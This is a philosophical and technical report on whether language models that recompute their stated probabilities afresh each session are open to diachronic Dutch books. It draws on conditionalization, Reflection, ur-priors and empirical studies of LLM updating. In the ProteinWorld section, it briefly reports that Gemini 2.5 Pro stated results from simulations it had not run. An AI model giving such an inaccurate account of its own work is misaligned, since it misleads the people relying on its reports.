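# Diachronic Dutch book arguments against language models that redraw their probabilities each session

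## Stated probabilities, bets and sessions

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for the agent who takes them however things turn out, although each bet is acceptable at the agent's own prices. Since the 1920s, philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets are placed at different times under a plan fixed in advance. A version of this argument can be made against language models, because a model works out a probability afresh in each conversation and may get a different number each time.

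Suppose a model gives a port strike next month a probability of 0.60, then gives it 0.50 in a new session with the same question and evidence. A ticket pays 1 if the strike happens and 0 otherwise. A bettor who knows both answers sells the model a ticket for 0.60 and buys an identical one from it for 0.50. If the strike happens, the two payouts cancel, and if it doesn't, neither ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.10 either way. This profit is guaranteed only if the bettor knows both probabilities before trading and the model accepts bets at both. A bettor who sells at 0.60 and hopes for a lower probability later could lose money.

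### Fair prices and the single-time Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Betting arguments turn credences into prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if there is a strike and 0 otherwise. To an agent with credence 0.6 in a strike, the ticket is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Its fair price is therefore 0.6, since the agent expects neither gain nor loss from buying or selling at that price. The fair price is the same fraction of the payout for a ticket of any size. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, an introductory essay, Peterson writes that a credence of X/Y makes it fair to pay X dollars for a bet that returns Y dollars.

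An ordinary Dutch book can be made with bets placed all at once. Suppose that A and B exclude each other and that one of them must happen. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent who assigns 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B. A bettor sells this agent a ticket on each, which pays 1 if it wins. The agent pays 1.1 for the two tickets and gets back 1, because exactly one of them wins, for a certain loss of 0.1. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the agent for 0.9 and collected 1. The bettor can guarantee a profit unless the probabilities add up to 1.

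Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, how likely a Democrat was to win the 2028 US presidential election, and in a separate chat how likely a candidate who is not a Democrat was to win. The answers were 50% and 55%, which add up to more than 100%. Someone who bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices would spend 1.05 and get back 1, losing 0.05.

A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers the general case. In the version that Andrews and Sarkar use in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the probabilities that someone gives to a finite collection of events fit some probability distribution if and only if no bettor can make a Dutch book against them. Such probabilities are called "coherent". Coherence has little to do with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by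 exactly 150% is coherent.

The port strike example is the same book. An agent who buys a ticket on "no strike" at 0.50 gains 0.50 if there is no strike and loses 0.50 if there is one, and selling a ticket on "strike" at 0.50 has the same result. So a model that gives a strike 0.60 in one session and 0.50 in another is as exploitable as an agent who holds 0.60 for a strike and 0.50 for no strike at the same time. But the model's numbers come from separate sessions. De Finetti's theorem concerns a single list of prices, so applying it to the model requires a further argument that numbers from two sessions belong on the same list.

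### How a model arrives at a number

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives an example in which a model follows the words "long explanations of AI are" with a probability of 0.4 for "dull", 0.3 for "fascinating" and 0.3 for "irrelevant". The software around the model then chooses a token. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token, so the output is "dull" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "dull" comes up about four times in ten. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

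A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token (greedy selection). At 1, the draw follows the probabilities that the model learned in training, as Zhu and Griffiths explain in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). Higher settings make the tokens' chances more equal. Andrews and Sarkar set the temperature to 1 wherever they could, but the services they used to access the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept the setting.

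Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. When the software samples, it draws each token of that reasoning too, and each draw depends on the ones before it. An early difference, such as which past strike the model mentions first, can therefore lead to a different final number.

The final number is itself made of tokens, and this is where two sorts of probability are easy to mix up. In another of Goldstein's examples, someone asks a model how likely A is, and the model gives 0.4 to the answer "30%", 0.3 to "10%" and 0.3 to "20%". The 0.4 is the chance that the model outputs the words "30%". It is not a probability of A. Under greedy selection the answer is 30% in every session. Under sampling it is sometimes 30%, sometimes 10% and sometimes 20%, and two sessions will disagree with probability 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66. (At least one real model is far steadier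 than this: GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave Andrews and Sarkar the same answer on all five tries for 95% of their questions.)

Goldstein compares the model with a person who thinks the true chance of A is 30%, 10% or 20%, with the same weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This person would take the average, 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and bet at 21% whenever anyone asked, whereas the model in the example never outputs 21%.

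Greedy selection would end the disagreement between sessions in this example, but it would not make the model safe from Dutch books. Goldstein adds an event B that cannot happen together with A, and chooses the token probabilities so that the most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", which should be 70%. A bettor sells the model tickets on A and on B for 0.70 in total, buys the ticket on "A or B" for 0.30, and keeps 0.40 whatever happens. The numbers are invented, and the general argument assumes that the model's token probabilities for related questions all reflect one underlying view of the facts. Still, the example helps distinguish two problems that the word "incoherent" can describe, namely probabilities that change from one session to the next and probabilities that stay the same but do not add up.

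The numbers a model states may not be its credences. Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors, including Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024), propose reading credences from the model's internal next-token probabilities instead. For a given prompt, the model computes those probabilities before sampling, so on this proposal sampling changes the answer but not the credence. Andrews and Sarkar take no side and treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may or may not match anything worth calling a belief. A bettor can trade only on what the model outputs, so this report uses "quote" to mean the probability that a model states in one session, treated as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket.

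### Why two sessions can disagree

A session is one conversation with no access to earlier conversations or their answers. The model works only from the text it receives, so nothing carries over into a new session. Even within a conversation, the software has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its main interface to Claude as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full history with each request. Anthropic also has a beta feature that stores a conversation on its own side, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. In a new session, the text doesn't include the earlier quote of 0.60, so the model can't use it to keep its new answer consistent. If an application pastes old answers into new prompts, the conversations are no longer separate sessions in this sense.

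The model stays the same between sessions. If the prompt is also identical, then in principle so are the token probabilities, and only random sampling can make the answers differ. Zhu and Griffiths isolated this source of disagreement by submitting identical prompts five times each at temperature 1 to GPT-4 and three other models of its period. By their standard, a judgment repeated without new information should come out the same, but the models' answers varied. A redraw is a new quote for the same question on the same evidence, obtained in a new session.

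Wording and context are another source of variation in stated probabilities. In separate chats, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and then for the chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". It answered 3% and 10%. Part of that gap may be sampling variation, since the team ran its prompts at a temperature of 0.7. Establishing that two wordings describe the same event also takes care. Another pair in the same test asks whether courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen-2.5-32B need not have contradicted itself when it gave probabilities of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down".

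Extra context can change a model's probabilities even when it has no bearing on the question. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities about a share's next daily return and added a short note from the user to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes they tried significantly increased the inconsistency among the model's probabilities for related events, in some cases by a factor of around ten. The result measures inconsistency among the probabilities, not how far each one moved, but the inconsistency could not have increased unless some of them had moved.

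Finally, the evidence may differ. If the union and the port sign a wage deal between Monday's session and Tuesday's, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is what one would hope to see. A bettor who happened to sell at Monday's price and buy at Tuesday's still makes 0.10, but that is luck: had the talks collapsed, the price would have gone up and the bettor would have lost. (A bettor who knows beforehand how an agent will respond to each possible piece of news is better placed.)

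The main problem with a model that redraws its probabilities is the sampling. New evidence can justify a new price, and a new wording at least gives the model something different to respond to. Between two redraws, only the outcome of a random draw changes, and that provides no evidence about the port.

### Who is betting

Every argument of this kind assumes that either the model or its operator trades at the probabilities the model states. Filbry and colleagues call this the fair-price assumption. Under it, an agent that assigns probability q to an event should be willing to buy the ticket at any price up to q and sell it at any price of q or more.

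People often have good reason to do neither. They can decline to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes further difficulties. A buyer pays now and may collect later, while a seller collects now and may pay later, so buying and selling a bet at the same price may not be worth the same. Bets that are acceptable singly may also be unacceptable together. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

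Goldstein removes some of these problems by stipulation. He imagines a prompt that puts the model in a casino with 1,000 dollars, where every bet settles at once and each dollar matters as much as the last. The prompt then asks for the price at which the model would be indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays 100 dollars. Immediate settlement removes the time lag, and valuing each dollar equally removes the problem of a dollar mattering more when it is needed for a bus fare. Within this game, the model has named one price for both buying and selling. But when the same model gives an ordinary forecast, it has not necessarily offered to trade with anyone.

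Most language models place no bets, so the "loss" in these arguments is often a measurement, with no money changing hands. Andrews and Sarkar state that the forecasts they collected are not tradable and that their "profits" measure the degree of incoherence, not a financial return. The model's loss also depends on which side the bettor takes. A bettor who mistakenly bought from the model at 0.60 and sold to it at 0.50 would lose 0.10 to it each time.

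The Dutch book can also be read without reference to money. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who introduced the "cunning bettor" in 1926, mentioned him only in passing. Ramsey's objection was that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, their choices will depend on how the options are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a qualified version of this: if an agent's credences guide how it values its options in the way the argument supposes, a Dutch book exposes a defect in those valuations, even if no bettor exploits it. Without that link between credence and valuation, the conclusion doesn't follow. On Ramsey's reading, the 0.10 in the port case is the difference between two valuations of the same ticket, and it becomes a sum of money only if an operator lets the model's quotes set real prices.

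## How a planned change of mind becomes a sure loss

In the port example, the bettor who sold at Monday's price and bought at Tuesday's was lucky, since the news in between could have pushed the price up. The philosopher David Lewis devised a set of bets that doesn't rely on luck, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. It works against an agent that has already decided how it will respond to a piece of news, if that plan conflicts with the prices it offers now.

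### Betting on a condition

Suppose the union and the port are still negotiating. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in E, the proposition that the talks break down this week. Its credence in A, a strike next month, is 0.6 if the talks break down and 0.2 if they don't. Its overall credence in a strike is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The 0.6 is its conditional credence in A given E, which is its credence in "A and E" divided by its credence in E, or 0.3/0.5.

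An agent's conditional credence sets its fair price for a called-off bet. Suppose the agent buys a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if there is a strike, and the seller refunds the 0.6 if the talks do not break down. By the agent's credences, it has a 0.3 chance of gaining 0.4 (breakdown and strike), a 0.2 chance of losing 0.6 (breakdown, no strike) and a 0.5 chance of getting its money back. The expected gain and expected loss are both 0.12, so 0.6 is a fair price.

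The bettor can replicate the called-off bet by buying two ordinary tickets, as in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives. One costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the talks break down and there is a strike. The other costs 0.3 and pays 0.6 if the talks do not break down. Together they cost 0.6 and pay exactly what the called-off bet pays.

### The bets

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should adopt its old credence in A given E as its new credence in A. In the port case, an agent that follows this rule moves from 0.4 to 0.6 when it hears that the talks have broken down. Suppose that this agent plans to move only to 0.5. The bettor knows the plan and makes up to three trades:

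1. Before the news, the bettor sells the agent the called-off bet on a strike for 0.6.
2. Also before the news, the bettor sells the agent, for 0.05, a small ticket that pays 0.1 if the talks break down.
3. If the talks break down, the bettor buys a ticket on a strike from the agent for 0.5.

Every trade is at a price that the agent considers fair at the time. The bettor's gains are as follows.

| | Breakdown, strike | Breakdown, no strike | No breakdown |
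|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet, sold at 0.6 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Small ticket on a breakdown, sold at 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Ticket on a strike, bought at 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 | no trade |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

If the talks break down, the bettor has sold a ticket on a strike for 0.6 and bought an identical one for 0.5, for a profit of 0.1 whether or not there is a strike. If the talks don't break down, those two trades bring in nothing. The small ticket makes the profit 0.05 in both cases, because the bettor sells it for 0.05 and pays out 0.1 on it only if the talks break down. In general, the profit is the gap between the conditional credence and the planned credence, multiplied by the credence in E. Here that is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.05. If the agent had planned a credence that was too high, such as 0.7, the bettor would have made the two strike trades in the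 opposite direction.

### What the bettor has to know

The bettor has to know the plan before the news comes, because otherwise they can't tell whether to sell first or buy first. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani describes someone who has a credence of 0.5 in the morning that rain will cancel the cricket, then sees storm clouds and is at 0.75 by lunchtime. A bettor who foresaw this could buy a ticket for 0.50 in the morning and sell it back for 0.75. But nobody would call the cricket fan irrational, and if this counted as a Dutch book, everyone who ever changed their mind would be open to one. Mahtani therefore lets the bettor know the agent's current credences at each moment, but not its future ones. For the Lewis-Teller bets, she also has to let the bettor know in advance what credence the agent would adopt if it learned E.

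Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that the bets guarantee a loss only for an agent that has committed itself to breaking the rule of conditionalization in a particular way. An agent with no plan, which hears about the breakdown and ends up at 0.5, breaks the rule without exposing itself to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts at most against planning to depart from conditionalization. It doesn't show that an agent must have a plan.

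The agent can face a sure loss even if it isn't certain that it will follow its plan. Suppose it thinks that, if the talks break down, there is a 0.8 chance that it will move to 0.5 as planned, and that whether it does so has no bearing on the strike. The bettor can replace "the talks break down" in the first two trades with "the talks break down and the agent moves to 0.5", to which the agent gives a probability of 0.4. The small ticket now sells for 0.04, and the bettor makes 0.04 in every case.

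The bettor also must not use facts that the agent lacks. Someone who has already seen a coin land tails can sell tickets on heads at 0.50 and never lose, even though the buyers have done nothing wrong.

A less obvious condition is that exactly one of the possible pieces of news must be true, as in the port case, where the agent learns either that the talks broke down or that they didn't. Gallow (2019) showed that when the possible pieces of news overlap, a bettor can exploit even an agent that conditionalizes. Suppose an agent knows that at least one of two coins landed heads, and gives 1/3 each to heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. Someone is about to name a coin that landed heads. If the agent learns only that the named coin landed heads, its credence in two heads rises to 1/2, whichever coin it is. So the bettor can buy a ticket on two heads from the agent for 1/3 now and sell it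 back for 1/2 later. The agent avoids this loss if it conditionalizes on the fuller fact that the speaker *named* that coin. If the speaker chooses at random when both are heads, the agent's credence in two heads then stays at 1/3.

Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that conditionalization is safe from a sure loss when exactly one of the possible pieces of news is true. If the agent will conditionalize, any ticket the bettor might trade after a breakdown has the same price as a called-off bet available today. The bettor's plan is therefore equivalent to a set of bets placed today at the agent's present prices, and no such set can guarantee a profit if those prices are coherent. In the port case, the bettor would sell at 0.6, buy back at 0.6 and make nothing.

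### Reflection, and agents who expect to be wrong

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), van Fraassen extended the argument to a principle he called Reflection. It requires that your present credence in A, given that your later credence in A will be r, be r. If you are sure that your credence will be 0.9 tomorrow, it should be 0.9 today. The bets against someone who violates Reflection are the Lewis-Teller bets, except that they depend on what the agent will later believe instead of on whether the talks break down.

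Mahtani gives the example of Delia, who has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. Delia thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and irrationally confident that kebabs are healthy, with a credence of 0.9. Her current credence that kebabs are healthy, conditional on this happening, is still 0.7. Early in the evening, a bettor buys a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" from her for 0.70, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her credence is 0.9 by 10pm. The bettor also sells her, for 0.04, a ticket that pays 0.20 if her credence reaches 0.9. If it does, the bettor sells her a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for 0.90. She then loses 0.20 on the kebab tickets and makes 0.16 on the other ticket, for a total loss of 0.04. If she stays sober, the first sale is cancelled and she still loses the 0.04 she paid for the second ticket.

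But Delia seems sensible. She knows that drink may distort her judgment, and she doesn't let that distortion affect what she thinks now. David Christensen (1991) described a starker case, in which someone has just taken a drug that will convince him within an hour that he can fly but won't affect his other faculties. Under Reflection, he should treat the prospect of this conviction as a reason to think that he can fly.

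William Talbott's example (1991) involves ordinary forgetting rather than drink or drugs. A woman who had spaghetti last night is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year, having forgotten this particular dinner, she will give it a probability of 0.1. That expectation doesn't justify lowering her credence to 0.1 now. Christopher Hitchcock tried to explain the case by noting that the bettor may need to remember what she has forgotten, and so has information she lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't help with the flying case, where the drug has no effect on memory.

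So a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from people who seem to be reasoning well. One response, which Christensen favoured, is to doubt that bets spread over time reveal inconsistency at all. R. A. Briggs and Mahtani both try to keep the argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection.

To distinguish incoherence from justified self-doubt, Briggs (2009) holds the bets fixed and considers how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the agent has different beliefs and would not have accepted them. An agent who gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A is incoherent because she pays 1.1 for tickets that return 1 in every situation. Delia's bets, however, could make money. Suppose that she stays sober and that kebabs are healthy. She loses the 0.04, the early kebab bet is off, and a kebab ticket at 0.90 would gain her 0.10, so the package would gain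 0.06. The package is certain to lose money only if she has the beliefs that would lead her to accept every bet in it. The bettor exploits Delia's low opinion of her future self, and that opinion may be correct.

Mahtani objects that this test may clear too many people. She introduces Fred, a student whose credence in a pet hypothesis is 0.7 given an experimental result, but who will get excited and jump to 0.9 if he sees that result. He gives the result a probability of 0.2. His numbers and bets are the same as Delia's, but he violates conditionalization. If the result doesn't occur and his hypothesis is true anyway, his package gains 0.06 too. Briggs avoids clearing Fred by considering only situations in which the evidence Fred actually gains is true, and Mahtani argues that this is the wrong restriction.

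Her own proposal starts from logical consistency. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but not inconsistent, because the sentence could be true if its words had other meanings. Someone who also believes that there is a pencil that isn't a fish is inconsistent whatever the words mean. Likewise, she counts an agent as incoherent only if the agent's bets would lose money under every interpretation of the sentences they are about. By this standard, Delia is not incoherent. Her early bets depend on the sentence "Delia's credence at 10pm is 0.9", while her late bet depends on what her credence actually is at 10pm. If "credence" meant something else, the sentence could be false while the late bet still went ahead, and she could gain 0.06. Fred's early and late bets, by contrast, all depend on the same sentence about the experiment, so a new interpretation applies to all of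 them and he loses 0.04 whatever the sentence means.

Reinterpreting "credence" is a rather artificial way to rescue Delia, and Briggs's appeal to self-doubt seems closer to why we think she is reasonable. But on both accounts, an agent can distrust its own later judgments without being incoherent. If a language model could predict that a later session's prompt would contain misleading material, it would likewise have good reason not to adopt that session's quote in advance.

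Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds, because she worries about forgetting. Under conditionalization, someone who is certain tonight that she is eating meatballs, and who learns nothing relevant over the next year, must still be certain a year later that she ate them that night. Yet people can forget what they ate without being incoherent. Mahtani suggests that a better principle might depend on all the evidence an agent has at a given time, not only on what it has learned since an earlier time.

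### Working the answer out again from scratch

A principle of that kind already exists, and it applies directly to language models. An agent can ignore its old credences entirely and still conditionalize, even though conditionalization defines the new credence in terms of the old one. So a model that computes its quote afresh in a new session, instead of revising the previous one, doesn't necessarily violate conditionalization.

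Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys rules of this type. An ur-prior is a fixed set of probabilities that encodes how the agent responds to any body of evidence. On one reading, these are the credences the agent should have if it had no evidence. At any time, the agent's credence in A should equal the ur-prior probability of A given its total evidence at that time.

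Let K be everything the agent knows about the port on Monday. Its credence in a strike given a breakdown is then the ur-prior probability of A given "K and E", which is 0.6. On Tuesday the talks break down. The agent discards Monday's numbers and looks up the ur-prior probability of A given its total evidence, which is now "K and E", so it gets 0.6 again. The bettor who sold the called-off bet at 0.6 has to buy the ticket back at 0.6, just as if the agent had updated its old credence. The agent doesn't need to remember Monday's quote because it still has the ur-prior and K, which determined that quote.

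Starting again is better in one respect, because it corrects earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on Tuesday, ends up at 0.5, and then receives more evidence on Wednesday. Updating from Tuesday's credence would carry the mistake forward, but if the agent goes back to the ur-prior and uses all its evidence, it reaches the answer it would have reached without the mistake. Meacham lists this among the reasons for preferring ur-priors to ordinary conditionalization.

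So a model that rebuilds its probabilities each session is exposed to a sure loss only if it departs from Meacham's rule. It may do so because its evidence is incomplete, because its answer depends on something other than the evidence, or because its output is partly random.

Lost evidence is the most familiar of these. In one of Meacham's examples, you learn that a fair coin landed heads and then forget the result. Ordinary conditionalization would have you remain certain of heads, which seems absurd. A rule that uses only current evidence returns you to 0.5, which seems right, but you lose money if a bettor knows in advance that you will forget. While you still remember the result, the bettor sells you a ticket on heads for 1, and after you have forgotten, buys an identical ticket back for 0.5. You lose 0.5 whether the coin landed heads or tails. If an application gives a model a news report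 in one session and omits it from the next, a bettor can make the same trade against the model's quotes. As in the spaghetti case, the bettor profits by remembering what the other party has lost, so it is hard to fault the second quote. The person who left out the report seems more to blame.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious departure from Meacham's rule, which gives the same answer for the same evidence, however the question is phrased. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different probabilities for two descriptions of the same death toll, it had no additional evidence about India and Pakistan. To the extent that the wording caused the gap, the model was not applying one fixed ur-prior to the facts. The same is true when an irrelevant remark about a phone battery shifts a model's probabilities. Random variation in a model's answers to an identical prompt is also a departure, because under Meacham's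 rule the ur-prior and the evidence fully determine the probabilities.

Meacham allows that people can sometimes change their credences without new evidence. For example, someone might come to care more about a theory's simplicity than about how much it unifies, and then find a different theory more plausible. But he considers such cases exceptions and holds that changing credences without new evidence is usually irrational.

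### Whether models follow Bayes' theorem

The usual test of how close real models come to this ideal uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the conditional credence from the credence before the evidence and how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the port case, the odds on a strike start at 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The agent considers a breakdown 2.25 times as likely if there is going to be a strike as if there isn't. Multiplying 2/3 by 2.25 gives 1.5, so the new odds are 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6.

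*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' token probabilities fit together in this way. In one example, a speaker says that they prefer reading social observers and then names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each author with and without the remark, and the probability it gave to the remark after each author. From these they calculated how far the remark should have shifted the log odds between the two authors and how far it did. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of categories, evidence and conversation histories.

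Larger models did better, with a correlation between expected and actual shifts of 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But every model shifted its probabilities too little. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1 between the expected and actual shifts, and the larger Llama model had a slope of 0.46. The agent in the port example, which stops at 0.5 when it should go to 0.6, has a slope of 0.5, so the Lewis-Teller victim is close to what Imran and colleagues measured. They tested only models of up to about 14 billion parameters that had no training beyond predicting text, and they are not sure why these models under-reacted. They also used token probabilities, which aren't quotes.

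Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on the probabilities they state. In a simulation called ProteinWorld, a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. Before each answer, its prompt contains a starting probability for every class, the rules that connect classes with measurements, and all the results so far. This is almost exactly the rebuild from a fixed prior. Without reasoning, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' theorem. The average gap between the probability they gave the true class and an ideal Bayesian experimenter's probability grew to more than 30 percentage points.

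Three of the five models can write out reasoning before they answer. With this switched on, their answers were close to the exact ones regardless of how many measurements they had seen. They applied the theorem correctly, and most of their errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version that requires numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could execute code, it wrote and ran a suitable program, and its answers closely matched the ideal ones.

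ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the strength of each piece of evidence. A forecast about a port strike comes with neither, and the results there are less encouraging. One test of updating on such questions uses a consequence of Reflection that statisticians call the martingale property. Your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The port agent satisfies this if it conditionalizes, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it plans to stop at 0.5 after a breakdown, the average is only 0.35, and the missing 0.05 is the bettor's profit. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves more generally that one can represent the move from a prior to a set of possible later credences as conditioning on something if and only if the prior and the later credences satisfy a general form of Reflection.

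If the property holds, a model's starting probability should not predict which way it will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions before and after reasoning on forecasting questions, contested value judgments and reviews of academic papers. A second model read the reasoning and scored how confident it sounded. Models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, across all three kinds of question and most of the models and prompts tested. Where the true answer was available, models that did this more also forecast less accurately.

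This doesn't quite demonstrate incoherence, because the martingale property concerns what an agent should expect given its own probabilities, whereas He and colleagues averaged what actually happened across many questions. A model whose first answers were only underconfident would show the same pattern as it gathered better reasons. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite bias, over-reaction to new data, in reasoning models searching for the best candidate among many combinations. It estimated the models' beliefs from both their written reasoning and the candidates they chose to test.

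A model's probabilities can also drift without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers in view, and its probabilities shifted over the early repetitions. Those answers were not new evidence about the question, so under Meacham's rule they should not have changed its probabilities.

Models might not forecast better if they followed Bayes' theorem exactly. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on practical tasks than an exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were poor to begin with. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent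 Actions* (2025) found that models' probabilities were often worse after they received extra information. It also had models bet on prediction markets, and in many cases they bet against the side their stated probabilities favoured. An operator who lets a model choose its own bets therefore can't assume that it will trade at the prices its stated probabilities imply.

Most of these results describe average tendencies, which are not enough to guarantee the Lewis-Teller bettor a profit. Someone who knows that a model usually moves its probabilities half as far as it should can expect to make money over many questions, but may lose on any one of them. To guarantee a gain of 0.05 on the port strike, the bettor has to know before the talks break down that the model's next quote will be 0.5, and a model that samples its answers may well quote 0.6 instead.

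## When independent redraws between sessions guarantee a loss

Random sampling seems to protect a model, because a bettor can't plan a trade around a quote they can't predict. To see how far this protection goes, suppose that no evidence arrives between sessions and only sampling changes the model's quotes. Each session's quote for a port strike is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean m, so a low quote on Monday makes a low quote on Tuesday neither more nor less likely.

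A bettor may trade in two sessions, on either side and in any quantity, at whatever price the model quotes. The bettor knows the distribution of quotes but sees each quote only when the model gives it. Mahtani limits her bettors in the same way, and her example of Delia, who suspects she might get drunk and overconfident, is the closest published case. The derivations about redraws in this section are this report's own, except where a source is named.

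### Plain tickets

Suppose the bettor can trade only tickets on the strike. A bettor who buys a ticket on Monday can be sure of a profit only by selling at a higher price on Tuesday. This is true however many tickets they sell. If they buy one ticket at q₁ and sell y tickets at q₂, they gain yq₂ − q₁ if there is no strike and (1 − q₁) − y(1 − q₂) if there is one. Both amounts are positive only if y is greater than q₁/q₂ and less than (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂), and such a y exists only if q₂ is greater than q₁. Likewise, a bettor who sells on Monday needs a lower price on Tuesday.

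A guaranteed profit therefore requires every possible Tuesday quote to be on the right side of Monday's. If both come from the same distribution, that can't happen, because Monday's quote may simply come up again. All the trades would then be at a single price, and the bettor could at best break even for certain. The same argument covers bets on any number of related events, provided that the quotes within each session are coherent. (If quotes can take any value in a range, an exact repeat is unlikely, but Tuesday's quote can still fall on the wrong side.)

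The bettor can still come close to a guaranteed profit. Suppose the model quotes 0.50 or 0.70 with equal probability each day, and Monday's quote is 0.50. The bettor buys a ticket. If Tuesday's quote is 0.70, they sell it for a profit of 0.20, and if it is 0.50, they sell it for what they paid. If Monday's quote is 0.70, they sell first and buy back on Tuesday. The bettor never loses and makes 0.20 half the time.

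If a third quote, 0.60, is also possible, the bettor has no safe trade when it comes up on Monday. A bettor who buys at 0.60 may face 0.50 on Tuesday, and one who sells may face 0.70. Either would then have to accept a loss of 0.10 or gamble on the strike. Staying out on Monday avoids this risk but earns nothing. If all three quotes are equally likely, a bettor who trades only when Monday's quote is 0.50 or 0.70 still never loses, and makes money in 4/9 of cases.

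### Random rules for changing one's mind

These results fit a theorem about agents who respond to evidence partly at random. The usual Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes that an agent's plan gives exactly one new set of credences for each piece of evidence. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) set out to remove this assumption, which he called "unwarranted" in a later paper.

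His example is Condi, a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She assigns probability 0.60 to Panama City and 0.20 to Pensacola, both in Florida, and 0.15 to Mobile and 0.05 to Biloxi, both outside it. If she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditionalization requires 0.75 for Panama City and 0.25 for Pensacola. Her rule instead gives her either 0.70 and 0.30 or 0.80 and 0.20. If she learns that it missed Florida, the rule splits her credence between Mobile and Biloxi in the same two ways. Yet no bettor can exploit her with bets on where the hurricane hit.

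Pettigrew proves that a random rule is safe from such bets under two conditions. The agent must become certain of whatever it learns, and its starting credences must be a weighted average of all the later credences the rule allows, with some weight on each. The weights can differ from the rule's chances of selecting each set of credences. Condi's starting credences are such an average, with weights of 0.4 on each of her two responses to "Florida" and 0.1 on each of her two responses to "not Florida".

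When no evidence arrives, only the averaging condition matters. A quote of 0.60 is an average of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, so the theorem also implies that a bettor can't exploit it. A quote of 0.50 is at the edge of the range, and any average that gives weight to a higher quote is above 0.50, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Pettigrew's converse result doesn't cover it either, because that result shows that a bettor can exploit an agent whose starting credences lie outside the range of averages altogether.

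The bettor's riskless chance of making 0.20 falls into this gap and depends on trading at exactly fair prices. Pettigrew counts only choices that the agent strictly prefers. If the model accepts only trades that favor it by at least 0.01, the bettor pays 0.51 for the ticket on Monday and, if the quote repeats, sells it for 0.49 and loses 0.02.

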